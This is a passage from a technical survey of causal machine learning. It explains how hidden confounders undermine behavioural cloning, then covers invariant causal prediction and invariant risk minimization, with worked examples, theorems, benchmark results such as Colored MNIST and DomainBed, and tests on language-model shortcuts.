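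Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning is valid if the learner sees all the direct causes of the expert's action and no hidden common cause affects that action. This agrees with Spencer and colleagues' easy regime. When the learner sees less, Zhang and colleagues use the π-backdoor criterion, which requires a set of the learner's inputs that makes action and reward independent once the arrows leaving the action are deleted from the causal graph. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert's reward by cloning from that set alone. Otherwise, the graph alone cannot guarantee success, though the recorded probabilities sometimes still allow it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to tasks with many decisions.

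In a second highway example, the tail light no longer affects the reward directly, and the drone also sees whether a car on the left is braking. That car responds to both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. The expert's speed did not depend on the weather, but the speed of a clone that uses the left car's braking as a clue to the hidden light does. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each clone's reward distribution and the expert's, which was 0.0018 without the left car's braking as an input and 0.2937 with it. More information made control worse, which is de Haan's telltale sign, and in this case unlimited data would not remove the problem.

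The two problems can also occur together. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes in the wind. The expert received the robot's true heading, but the learner received only a compass reading that the wind disturbed. When the wind in the tests differed from the wind in the demonstrations, plain cloning and three other standard methods all had a success rate of 0%. Cloning without the compass succeeded in 77.9% of trials in a medium maze, where the expert succeeded in 87.6%.

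In a larger maze the figures were 39.8% and 55.9%. The clone followed the expert's path at first, then drifted off it and could not get back, as the compounding-error argument predicts. With a humanoid robot, cloning with the right inputs succeeded in 10.4% of trials, compared with 24.7% for a method that also practiced in the environment and 33.8% for the expert. Tagor and colleagues gave their methods the correct causal graph, which a developer often won't have. The methods with the compass did about as well as the others when the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the problem.

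### Noise in the recorded actions

Sometimes even the expert does not see the confounder. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a pilot who tries to fly a quadcopter straight in gusty wind. They side with Spencer and colleagues about de Haan's experiments, and two of them also worked on that paper, but they regard the wind as a real confounder. A gust pushes the craft to the left and is still turning it left a moment later. The recordings therefore suggest that a pilot who is too far left should steer further left. In their model the recorded action is

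a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}

where π_E is what the expert intends and u is the wind. The older gust u_{t−1} also helped to determine the state s_t, so the average action recorded in a state differs from what the expert would do if somebody placed the craft there.

Suppose, to simplify, that the craft's position is its earlier position plus the last gust, that these two are independent and vary equally, and that the pilot always steers back by half the distance. On average, the gust accounts for half of any recorded displacement and is still pushing the craft outward by that same amount. The push cancels the pilot's correction, so a clone learns not to steer at all. Because the earlier position is unrelated to the gust, grouping the recordings by earlier position averages out the gusts and recovers the pilot's correction of one half. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

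Swamy and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea. DoubIL first clones the expert, uses the clone and a simulator to generate fresh current states from each earlier state, and then trains a policy to predict the recorded actions from those simulated states. ResiduIL needs no simulator and instead trains the policy against a second network that predicts the policy's remaining errors from the earlier state. In two simulated running tasks, both algorithms clearly beat cloning and nearly matched the expert when they had enough data. Swamy and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the action. The longer the noise lasts, the older the state the learner has to use as the instrument, and older states predict the current one less well.

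Real recordings may contain both kinds of hidden variable. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline prices. The staff who set prices know about seasonal events that the dataset omits, but they don't know in advance how operating costs will fluctuate and alter the prices. Past prices help a learner infer the events, but the costs affect those prices too. The paper's algorithm uses the whole history to infer what the expert knew, and only the older part of it as an instrumental variable to correct for noise such as the costs. This requires assuming that the noise is additive and fades within a known number of steps. Even then, the learner recovers only the expert's average action given the history, because the dataset omits the events.

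### Models that treat their own actions as evidence

A policy with memory can also go wrong when it treats its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and treats it as separate from the confounding in de Haan's work. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The variable θ is the number of the prize box, and each box is equally likely to be the one. An expert who knows θ always opens the prize box, and a model learns from recordings that show the chosen box a and its contents but not θ.

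When the model watches the expert, the choice reveals where the prize is:

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

That is correct as a prediction about the expert. Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know θ, so it picks a box at random, and its choice gives no information about where the prize is:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2

If the model keeps using the first formula, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks. The error comes from the factor P(θ | a), which applies when an expert who knew θ chose the action.

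The mistake can persist over many steps. Ortega and colleagues describe a game with five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert tries a machine and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any other, by 3. But if the model counts its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they double after a loss. In two of the three sample runs in the paper, the model that made this mistake kept returning to a wrong machine. The model that treated its actions as interventions mostly played the best machine by the end.

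The same can happen to a language model, which reads its own earlier words along with the user's. If a restaurant's chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, that guess becomes part of the text it uses to predict its next answer. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm unless the user's words leave the situation ambiguous. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) traces latching in control tasks to the same mistake. A policy trained only on the expert's histories tends to repeat even a first action that it chose at random. Training on histories the policy produced itself avoids the mistake.

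In Ortega and colleagues' remedy, the model acts during training, and an expert who knows the hidden variable θ then says what the right action would have been. DAgger uses a similar procedure for a different reason. Its benefit shrinks as the model comes closer to predicting the expert perfectly, whereas the error from a hidden θ remains however large the model and the dataset are.

### What more data can fix

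Asking the expert can help in both situations, so an improvement from DAgger doesn't show which problem a policy had. The difference matters when a developer decides what data to collect. If the problem is covariate shift, the useful examples are ones like a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off. These are rare in ordinary recordings, at 20 in every 10,000 frames in the invented example. Labeling the states the policy itself reaches yields them faster, and a developer can use a simulator to find which existing examples to weight more heavily.

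If the expert knew something that the recordings leave out, more recordings only give a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. In the box game, every box the expert opens contains a prize. However many games the expert played, the recordings would look the same if both boxes always contained prizes, in which case P(prize | do(a)) would be 1 instead of 1/2. A few games by a player who doesn't know where the prize is would probably be enough to distinguish the two cases.

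## How can invariance across environments reveal spurious features?

Some researchers in causal machine learning have built training methods on comparisons like the one between the two players in the box game. They keep data from different sources separate and look for relations that are the same in every source. They call each source an environment, meaning data from one condition, such as a place, period or experimental setting.

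Suppose a second weather station has the same climate as the first, but a prankster there holds the barometer's mercury down on half of all days. With the invented numbers from before, a low reading means a 50% chance of a storm at the first station and about 25% at the second, while low air pressure means a 70% chance at both. Someone who compares the two stations' records can see that the reading is the unreliable predictor without knowing about the prankster.

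### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this comparison into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. They assume that a linear rule with the same weights produces the target Y in every environment e:

Y^e = μ + γ · X^e + ε^e

The weights γ are zero for all features outside some set S*. The noise ε^e is independent of the features in S* and has the same distribution in every environment, while the features may follow any distribution. Peters and colleagues prove that Y's direct causes form such a set if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. Such interventions don't change the equation for Y in the structural causal model, so regressing Y on its direct causes gives the same weights and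 the same spread of errors in each environment. If the regression omits a cause or includes an effect of Y, its results usually differ between environments.

For each subset of the features, the procedure fits a regression and tests whether the weights and the leftover errors are the same across environments. It then returns the features shared by all the subsets that pass. If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant subset at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95% the returned features are all direct causes. This is because S*, the set of direct causes, passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, any feature shared by all the passing subsets must be in S*.

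This guarantee rules out false discoveries, but the procedure can miss real causes. With only one environment, even the empty subset passes the test, so the procedure returns nothing. Adding more varied environments eliminates more subsets and can only enlarge the set of identifiable causes. Researchers do not have to know which variables an intervention changed, which is useful when the environments are different hospitals or countries. But they must not sort the data into environments by Y or by anything Y affects, since this could change the relation between Y and its causes.

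In their largest test, Peters and colleagues used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes to predict which genes affect which others. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other of strains that each had a single gene deleted. They checked each prediction against a deletion left out of the data used to make it. The procedure named eight gene pairs that they could check, and six were right, while random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. No competing method had more than two right among its top eight. But the result depended partly on the settings. With a looser requirement on how well the regression had to fit, 9 of 21 pairs were right.

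The main drawback is the size of the search, which doubles with every additional feature. A dataset describing school pupils by 13 attributes had 8,192 subsets of attributes, of which 1,565 passed the invariance test. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues first used an ordinary prediction method to pick ten candidate genes per target, then tested the 176 subsets of at most three candidates. Without the first step, they would have had about 39 billion subsets of that size to test per target. Preselecting candidates preserves the guarantee only if they include all the true causes.

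A better search algorithm is unlikely to solve this in general. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) considers just two environments with linear relations and exactly known correlations. It proves that deciding whether any nonempty set of features has the same nonzero regression weights in both is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. This result concerns the worst case, and the paper also gives a method that is fast when the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure.

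Searching over subsets of input variables would not help much with images, even if it took little compute. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that single pixels are not meaningful causes of anything, so the learner has to construct its features as well as choose among them. They also object to shuffling data before training, because it discards information about where each example came from.

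### Why low training error favors the wrong feature

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the problem with a three-line model, where N(0, σ²) is fresh random noise with mean 0 and variance σ²:

X1 := N(0, σ²)

Y := X1 + N(0, σ²)

X2 := Y + N(0, 1)

X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2, so X2 is a spurious feature for predicting Y. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

If we know X1, the only uncertain part of Y is its noise. The difference X2 − X1 equals that noise plus a little more, of variance 1. The best estimate of Y's noise is therefore a fraction σ²/(σ² + 1) of the difference, which gives the joint regression

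Ŷ = X1 + σ²/(σ² + 1) · (X2 − X1)

Regressing Y on both X1 and X2 gives X2 a weight of 10/11 = 0.909 in the first environment and 20/21 = 0.952 in the second. X1 gets only the remaining 0.091 and 0.048, because X2 is nearly a copy of Y. Regressing on X2 alone also gives weights that differ between environments, 0.952 and 0.976. Regressing on X1 alone gives a weight of exactly 1 in both.

A rule with weights v1 and v2 has the expected squared error

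R = σ²(1 − v1 − v2)² + σ²(1 − v2)² + v2²

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) on equal amounts of data from both environments gives the same result as training on a single environment with σ² = 15, which is a weight of 15/16 on X2. Pooling the data hides the change in this weight from 0.909 to 0.952 between environments, which was the clue that something was wrong with X2.

Minimizing the largest error in any training environment gives X2 more weight than pooling does. For any fixed weights, R grows with σ², so the environment with σ² = 20 always has the largest error. The method therefore fits that environment and gives X2 a weight of 0.952. Some versions first subtract a baseline from each environment's error so that noisy environments do not dominate. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the solution is still a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments'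 errors. In this example, every weighted average acts like one environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so the weight on X2 stays between 0.909 and 0.952.

| Rule | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Error at σ² = 10 | Error at σ² = 20 | Error at σ² = 0.1 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Worst-case training | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
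| X1 alone | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 |

Using X2 cuts the error more than tenfold in both training environments, so choosing predictors only by training error will not select X1 alone. But in a new environment with little noise, the pooled rule's error is almost nine times that of the causal rule. If somebody sets X2 to one million, the pooled rule predicts a Y of about 937,500 almost regardless of X1, while the causal rule's error does not change.

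### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction would not identify the right feature here either. The residuals of the regression on X1 have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects X1 too. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which allows the size of the error to vary between environments as long as the best way to use the chosen features is the same in all of them.

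They split the model into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the problem

min over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: for every training environment e, w minimizes R^e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄

Here w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w, and R^e is the expected error in environment e. Minimizing the sum, which is the ordinary training error, keeps the method from settling on useless features, since a representation that discards everything can also be invariant. The constraint means that no other predictor using only the features in Φ has lower error than w in any of the environments. For squared error and the usual classification loss, this requires the average of Y for given feature values to be the same in every environment where those values occur.

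Checking the constraint exactly would require solving a separate training problem for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty and call the practical version IRMv1:

min over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w · Φ)‖² ]

Φ now outputs the prediction, and w is a dummy multiplier on that prediction, fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the error in environment e would change if w moved away from 1. If the gradient is zero, scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce that error. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to training error.

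For the pooled rule in the example, the gradient is +0.586 at σ² = 10 and −0.586 at σ² = 20. Slightly smaller predictions would reduce the loss in the first environment, and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ERM leaves the rule unchanged. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they can't cancel.

A little algebra shows which linear rules have no penalty at all. Setting the gradient to zero in one environment gives

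v2² = σ² · [(v1 + v2)(1 − v1 − v2) + v2(1 − v2)]

The left side is the same in both environments, while σ² on the right doubles. Both sides must therefore be zero, so v2 = 0 and v1 is either 0 or 1. Always predicting zero gives a total error of 60 across the two environments, while predicting from X1 alone gives 30, so minimizing the error term selects X1.

With a finite λ, IRMv1 trades off error against its penalty. The pooled rule's total error is 1.9 and its total penalty is 0.69, so λ has to exceed about 41 before the objective ranks X1 alone above the pooled rule. Even then, rules that keep some weight on X2 can score better than X1 alone, and this weight approaches zero only as λ grows without limit.

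Arjovsky and colleagues show that a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, fails in their example. If Φ shrinks X2 to a thousandth of its size, the best classifier multiplies it by a thousand and recovers all its information. The distance grows as X2 shrinks and drops to zero only when X2 is gone entirely, so training by small steps would never remove X2. The gradient penalty falls smoothly toward that point, but it is a weaker check than the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) presents simple problems where the penalty accepts rules that the constraint would exclude.

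Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose making the errors equal across environments. Their simpler objective adds the variance of the environments' errors to the sum of those errors. This can help when the mix of inputs also changes between environments, which IRM does not account for. In the three-line model, however, it would select the wrong feature, because the rule Ŷ = X2 has an error of exactly 1 in both environments, while using X1 alone gives errors of 10 and 20. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method does poorly when some environments are noisier than others.

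### Which environments count, and how many are needed

The training environments stand in for a much larger set, which includes conditions nobody has yet observed. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor whose largest error over this whole set is as small as possible. No predictor could cope with arbitrary changes, so they admit only environments that arise from valid interventions. An intervention is valid if the causal graph still has no cycles, if

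E[Y^e | Pa(Y)] = E[Y | Pa(Y)]

where Pa(Y) stands for Y's direct causes, and if the variance of Y given those causes stays within a finite range. In other words, the mean of Y given its causes must not change. Setting X2 to a million is valid, and so is raising the noise in Y from 10 to 20, which Peters and colleagues' assumption excludes. Replacing Y := X1 + noise with Y := 2·X1 + noise is not valid, because no single rule would then be right in both environments. Similarly, a reward model's environments would violate the condition if one group of labelers valued the same qualities of an answer differently from another group.

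For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in enough training environments carries over to all valid ones. They assume

Y^e = γ · Z1^e + ε^e, with X^e = S(Z1^e, Z2^e)

Z1 contains hidden variables with a stable relation to Y, and the noise ε is independent of them and has mean zero. Z2 may correlate with Z1 and with the noise in any way. The fixed matrix S mixes Z1 and Z2 into d observed inputs, from which it must be possible to recover Z1. No single input has to be a pure cause, which is an advance over searching through subsets. Let r be the rank of Φ, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. If the predictor is invariant in more than

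d − r + d/r

training environments, and these are in "linear general position", then it is invariant in all of them. General position means roughly that each new environment rules out some candidate solutions that the others allow. Two random halves of one dataset do not qualify, but almost any environments with different correlations among the inputs do.

In the three-line model, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments, although the algebra above needed only two. With 1,000 inputs and 10 features, it requires more than 1,090. Keeping 100 features would lower this to more than 910, still far more than most developers could collect. Arjovsky and colleagues call the requirement pessimistic and expect two environments to be enough in many problems. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the theorem does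 not connect r to the solution that IRM's objective produces. Arjovsky and colleagues had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues found serious failures in the nonlinear case.

### Colored digits

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the three-line model, with ten-dimensional features, three environments and, in some variants, a hidden confounder. IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than either ERM or invariant causal prediction in all eight variants. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most features, including real causes.

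Their better-known test is Colored MNIST, which uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but the experimenters flip it at random in 25% of cases. They then color each digit red if its final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colors in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

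A red digit thus has label 1 about 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second, while a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 75% of the time in both. Color predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, but only shape's relationship to the label stays the same between them. The table gives the resulting accuracies in percent. The worst-case training row comes from Krueger and colleagues, and the other rows come from Arjovsky and colleagues.

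| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Worst-case training | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

A rule that followed color alone would score 85% in training and 10% in the test. ERM's scores are close to these, though slightly higher in training, probably because the network also memorized some of the flipped labels. Kamath and colleagues calculated the exact ERM solution for a simplified version with one bit for shape and one for color. When the two conflict, the solution is less confident but still predicts the label that color indicates. Worst-case training fails for the same reason as in the three-line model, since even in the less favorable training environment color predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and shape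 only 75%.

IRM's 66.9% accuracy is much higher than ERM's, but still six points below that of a network that never saw color. Arjovsky and colleagues report that IRM's predictions were not perfectly invariant, especially where the network was most confident and had few examples to learn from. Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem does not cover this problem, because flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise. Krueger and colleagues report that some of the accuracies in their comparison came from tuning on the test set, which a developer facing an unknown environment could not do.

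Ignoring color also lowers accuracy where color is still predictive. IRM was about 17 points less accurate than ERM in the training environments, and it would also be less accurate in any new environment that resembled them. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. If the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures from one source and 70% from another, an invariant predictor ignores the background, and can lose accuracy wherever the background still matches more than half the time. Their method therefore has a setting that shifts it gradually from the most predictive rule to the invariant one.

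Arjovsky and colleagues do not expect every task to benefit from invariance. When people label pictures, the picture causes the label. If all the labelers apply the same standard, the full picture predicts the label in the same way in every environment, so requiring invariance excludes nothing. Ordinary training can then succeed with enough data and a large enough network, much as in Spencer and colleagues' easy regime for imitation. Arjovsky and colleagues think invariance can help more when the target is not a person's response to the input, such as when predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray. Reward models have features of both cases, because their labels are people's responses but the true reward is not.

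## When does invariant risk minimization fail?

Colored MNIST has two training environments and a single spurious feature, but real images and texts contain many features whose relation to the label changes from source to source. Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many environments IRM needs as the number of such features grows.

### Too few environments

In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and it shifts the average of every feature:

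z_c ~ N(y · μ_c, σ_c² I)

z_e ~ N(y · μ_e, σ_e² I)

The d_c features in z_c are invariant because μ_c and σ_c² are the same in every environment. The d_e features in z_e are environmental, with μ_e and σ_e² specific to each environment. The learner receives only x = f(z_c, z_e), a mixture that preserves all the information in both groups. The right predictor makes the best use of z_c and ignores z_e. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective rather than sampling noise.

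If f and the representation are linear and E, the number of training environments, exceeds d_e, every useful representation that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores z_e, apart from degenerate cases. If instead E ≤ d_e and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses z_e, and has a lower error than the right predictor. IRM picks the representation with the lowest error among those that satisfy its constraint, so in this case it relies on environmental features.

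In an invented example of this failure, one invariant feature has mean y, and two environmental features have means 2y and y in the first environment and y and 2y in the second. All three features have variance 1. For a feature with mean m·y and variance s², the best weight in a logistic classifier is 2m/s². The best weight for the first environmental feature by itself is therefore 4 in one environment and 2 in the other, so the constraint excludes it. But the sum of the two environmental features has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is always 3, and IRM keeps it. Together with the invariant feature, the sum gives about 99% accuracy in training, while the invariant feature alone gives 84%. If a new environment reverses the signs of both environmental means, IRM's accuracy falls to about 7%, while the invariant feature alone still gives 84%.

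The general proof depends on finding weights p on the environmental features that make their combination equally useful in every environment. Each environment adds one equation, p · μ_e = σ_e² · k, where k is the same for every environment. There are d_e weights, so a solution exists as long as there are at most d_e environments. A third environment in which both means are 2y would rule out the sum in the example, because the best weight on the sum there is 4.

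For 1,000 inputs with 10 invariant features, this threshold requires more than 990 environments, compared with more than 1,090 in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem. Their theorem shows only that this many environments are sufficient, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is also necessary. In this model, two environments are enough only if there is a single environmental feature.

### A predictor that only looks invariant

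With a nonlinear representation, such as a neural network, exceeding the threshold no longer guarantees success. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a bad predictor that incurs almost no IRM penalty. They draw balls in the space of z_e around the centers of the training data. Inside the balls, the representation passes on only z_c. Outside them, it passes on everything, and the classifier uses the same weights as ERM.

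In high dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian cloud lies at about the same distance from its center, so a slightly larger ball contains almost every training example. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, that distance is about 10, and a ball of radius 14 leaves out fewer than four examples in a million. The practical version of IRM averages its penalty over the training examples, so the bad predictor's penalty is close to zero. Its training error is even slightly lower than the right predictor's, because it uses more information on the few examples outside the balls. The number of examples needed to tell the two predictors apart grows exponentially with d_e, the number of environmental features.

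If a new environment's center is far enough from all the old centers, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlations between the environmental features and the label are also strongly reversed, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several similar methods, including Krueger and colleagues' variance penalty.

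The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. It doesn't apply to Colored MNIST, because all its environments contain the same combinations of digit and color in different proportions.

### Representations that encode the environment

Networks can satisfy IRM's constraint in a similar way in practice. The constraint compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one of them, so a network that gives each environment its own feature values leaves nothing to compare. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) changes the colored digits so that networks benefit from doing this. In the first training environment, 90% of the digits have label 1, and most of those are green.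 In the second, 10% have label 1, and most of those are blue. Digits with label 0 are mostly red in both.

Color now helps identify the environment, and the environment predicts the label. When 90% of the digits have the typical color for their group, a rule that guesses the environment from the color, then the label from the environment, is right on 88% of training images, compared with 75% for a rule that uses the digit's shape. In the test environment, the two labels are equally common and most digits with label 1 are red. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

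| Method | 80% typical color | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| IRM | 58.0 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| IRM with feature matching | 70.2 | 63.9 | 49.3 |
| Network trained on gray images | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.6 |

IRM still beat ERM, but it did no better than chance. Guo and colleagues propose feature matching as a remedy, in which a second network is trained to predict the environment from the features and the label, and the first network is trained to prevent this. Feature matching helped a lot in the two milder cases but not at all in the hardest one. Matching without IRM's penalty did about as badly as ERM, and balancing the labels within each environment did not fix plain IRM.

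### What the gradient penalty lets through

The failures so far do not depend on how well anyone solves IRM's optimization problem. IRMv1, the version people use in practice, has a further weakness. Kamath and colleagues found it by reducing the colored digits to two bits. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X1, which stands for shape, equals Y except that it flips 10% of the time in every environment. X2, which stands for color, equals Y except that it flips with a probability β that depends on the environment. The training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25.

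Let a be the prediction when both bits are 1, and b the prediction when X1 = 1 and X2 = −1, with opposite signs for the opposite inputs. For squared error, IRMv1's gradient is zero when the average squared prediction equals the average of prediction times label:

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

Both sides are linear in β, so a pair (a, b) that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. Four pairs do this. Two are truly invariant: one always predicts zero, and the other, a = b = 0.8, ignores color. The remaining two, a = 0.956, b = 0.294 and the same numbers swapped, depend on color.

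They pass because the gradient checks only the overall scale of the predictions. At β = 0.2, the correct averages of Y are 0.946 when the bits agree and 0.385 when they conflict. The third pair is slightly too high when the bits agree, which is the more common case, and clearly too low when they conflict, so the two errors cancel in the gradient. IRM's original constraint would check each case separately.

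The third pair has the lowest training error of the four, so IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight selects it. The table gives half the mean squared error. In the test environment, color usually indicates the wrong label (β = 0.9).

| Environment | ERM | IRM, exact constraint | IRM, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| β = 0.9 (test) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

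Kamath and colleagues report a loss of 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but the predictor they give has a loss of 0.30. With either figure, the practical method, IRMv1, does worse than ordinary training. Raising the penalty weight makes IRMv1 rely more on color, and adding more environments with β below 0.28 changes nothing. All three predictors make the same yes-or-no decisions here and differ only in confidence, so IRMv1's higher loss would not show up as lower accuracy. In tests with real digit images, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally badly in the corresponding setup. IRMv1 did more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed shape and color separately.

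Solving the exact problem would also cause trouble, because finite samples are never perfectly invariant. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM works, with a 25% flip rate for shape, and shifted the flip rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling error. After the shift, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the gradient condition exactly. A moderate penalty weight avoids this, but the researchers know of no principled way to choose it.

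### What the benchmarks measured

The choice of penalty weight also matters for the best-known evidence against IRM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for methods that train on several environments and predict in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also helped invent IRM, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, tuning each method equally. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% in the new environments and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of their three ways of choosing settings.

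Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM with ERM on Colored MNIST, averaging accuracy across test environments. When they chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. When they chose settings by accuracy in the test environment, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM to 58.5%. Held-out accuracy in the training environments is higher for models that use color, so using it to choose IRM's penalty weight tends to defeat the penalty's purpose. Since developers cannot tune on an unknown environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

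The other six datasets test IRM's central claim less well. Their environments differ in how the images look (some contain photographs and others cartoons, for example), and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that this difference probably provides little information about how image and label are related. IRM is designed to discard correlations that vary between environments, so it has little to gain when they hardly change.

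More recent work mostly agrees with these negative findings. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits when there are few environments. It proposes extrapolating the penalty to create artificial variety. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews evidence from language tasks and concludes that IRM's advantage depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) still argues for invariance as a principle but concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". He attributes this to labels that carry only a few bits of information each and to an optimization problem so hard that researchers had to approximate it.

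### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) reported more favorable results in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, where they built the environments around known shortcuts. They used DistilBERT, a small language model that turns a text into 768 numbers. They left it unchanged and trained a single linear layer on top, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a plot summary describes a thriller or a romance.

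They created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted a word determined by the label. In the second, a hidden coin flip influenced both the label and the inserted text. In the third, they selected examples so that an existing feature of the text usually matched the label. The shortcut matched the label at different rates in the two training environments, for example in 70% and 90% of texts, and in the test data this relation was reversed. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with ERM first and IRM second.

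| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the word | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection of examples | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM won all nine comparisons. On data like the training data, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

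Grunenwald and colleagues then tested a correlation already present in the data, the association between gender and profession in a collection of online biographies. They resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other, and reversed the association in the test. Over ten pairs of professions, IRM raised mean test accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, where IRM reached 47.1% and ERM 8.4%.

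The gain was smaller when the shortcut had meaning of its own. In film reviews, the researchers inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

These results are compatible with the theory above. Each experiment varied one shortcut across two environments, which roughly meets Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear threshold. A linear layer on fixed features also cannot isolate balls around the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that IRM may behave differently when developers train the whole language model, as they usually do.

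### When IRM is optimal

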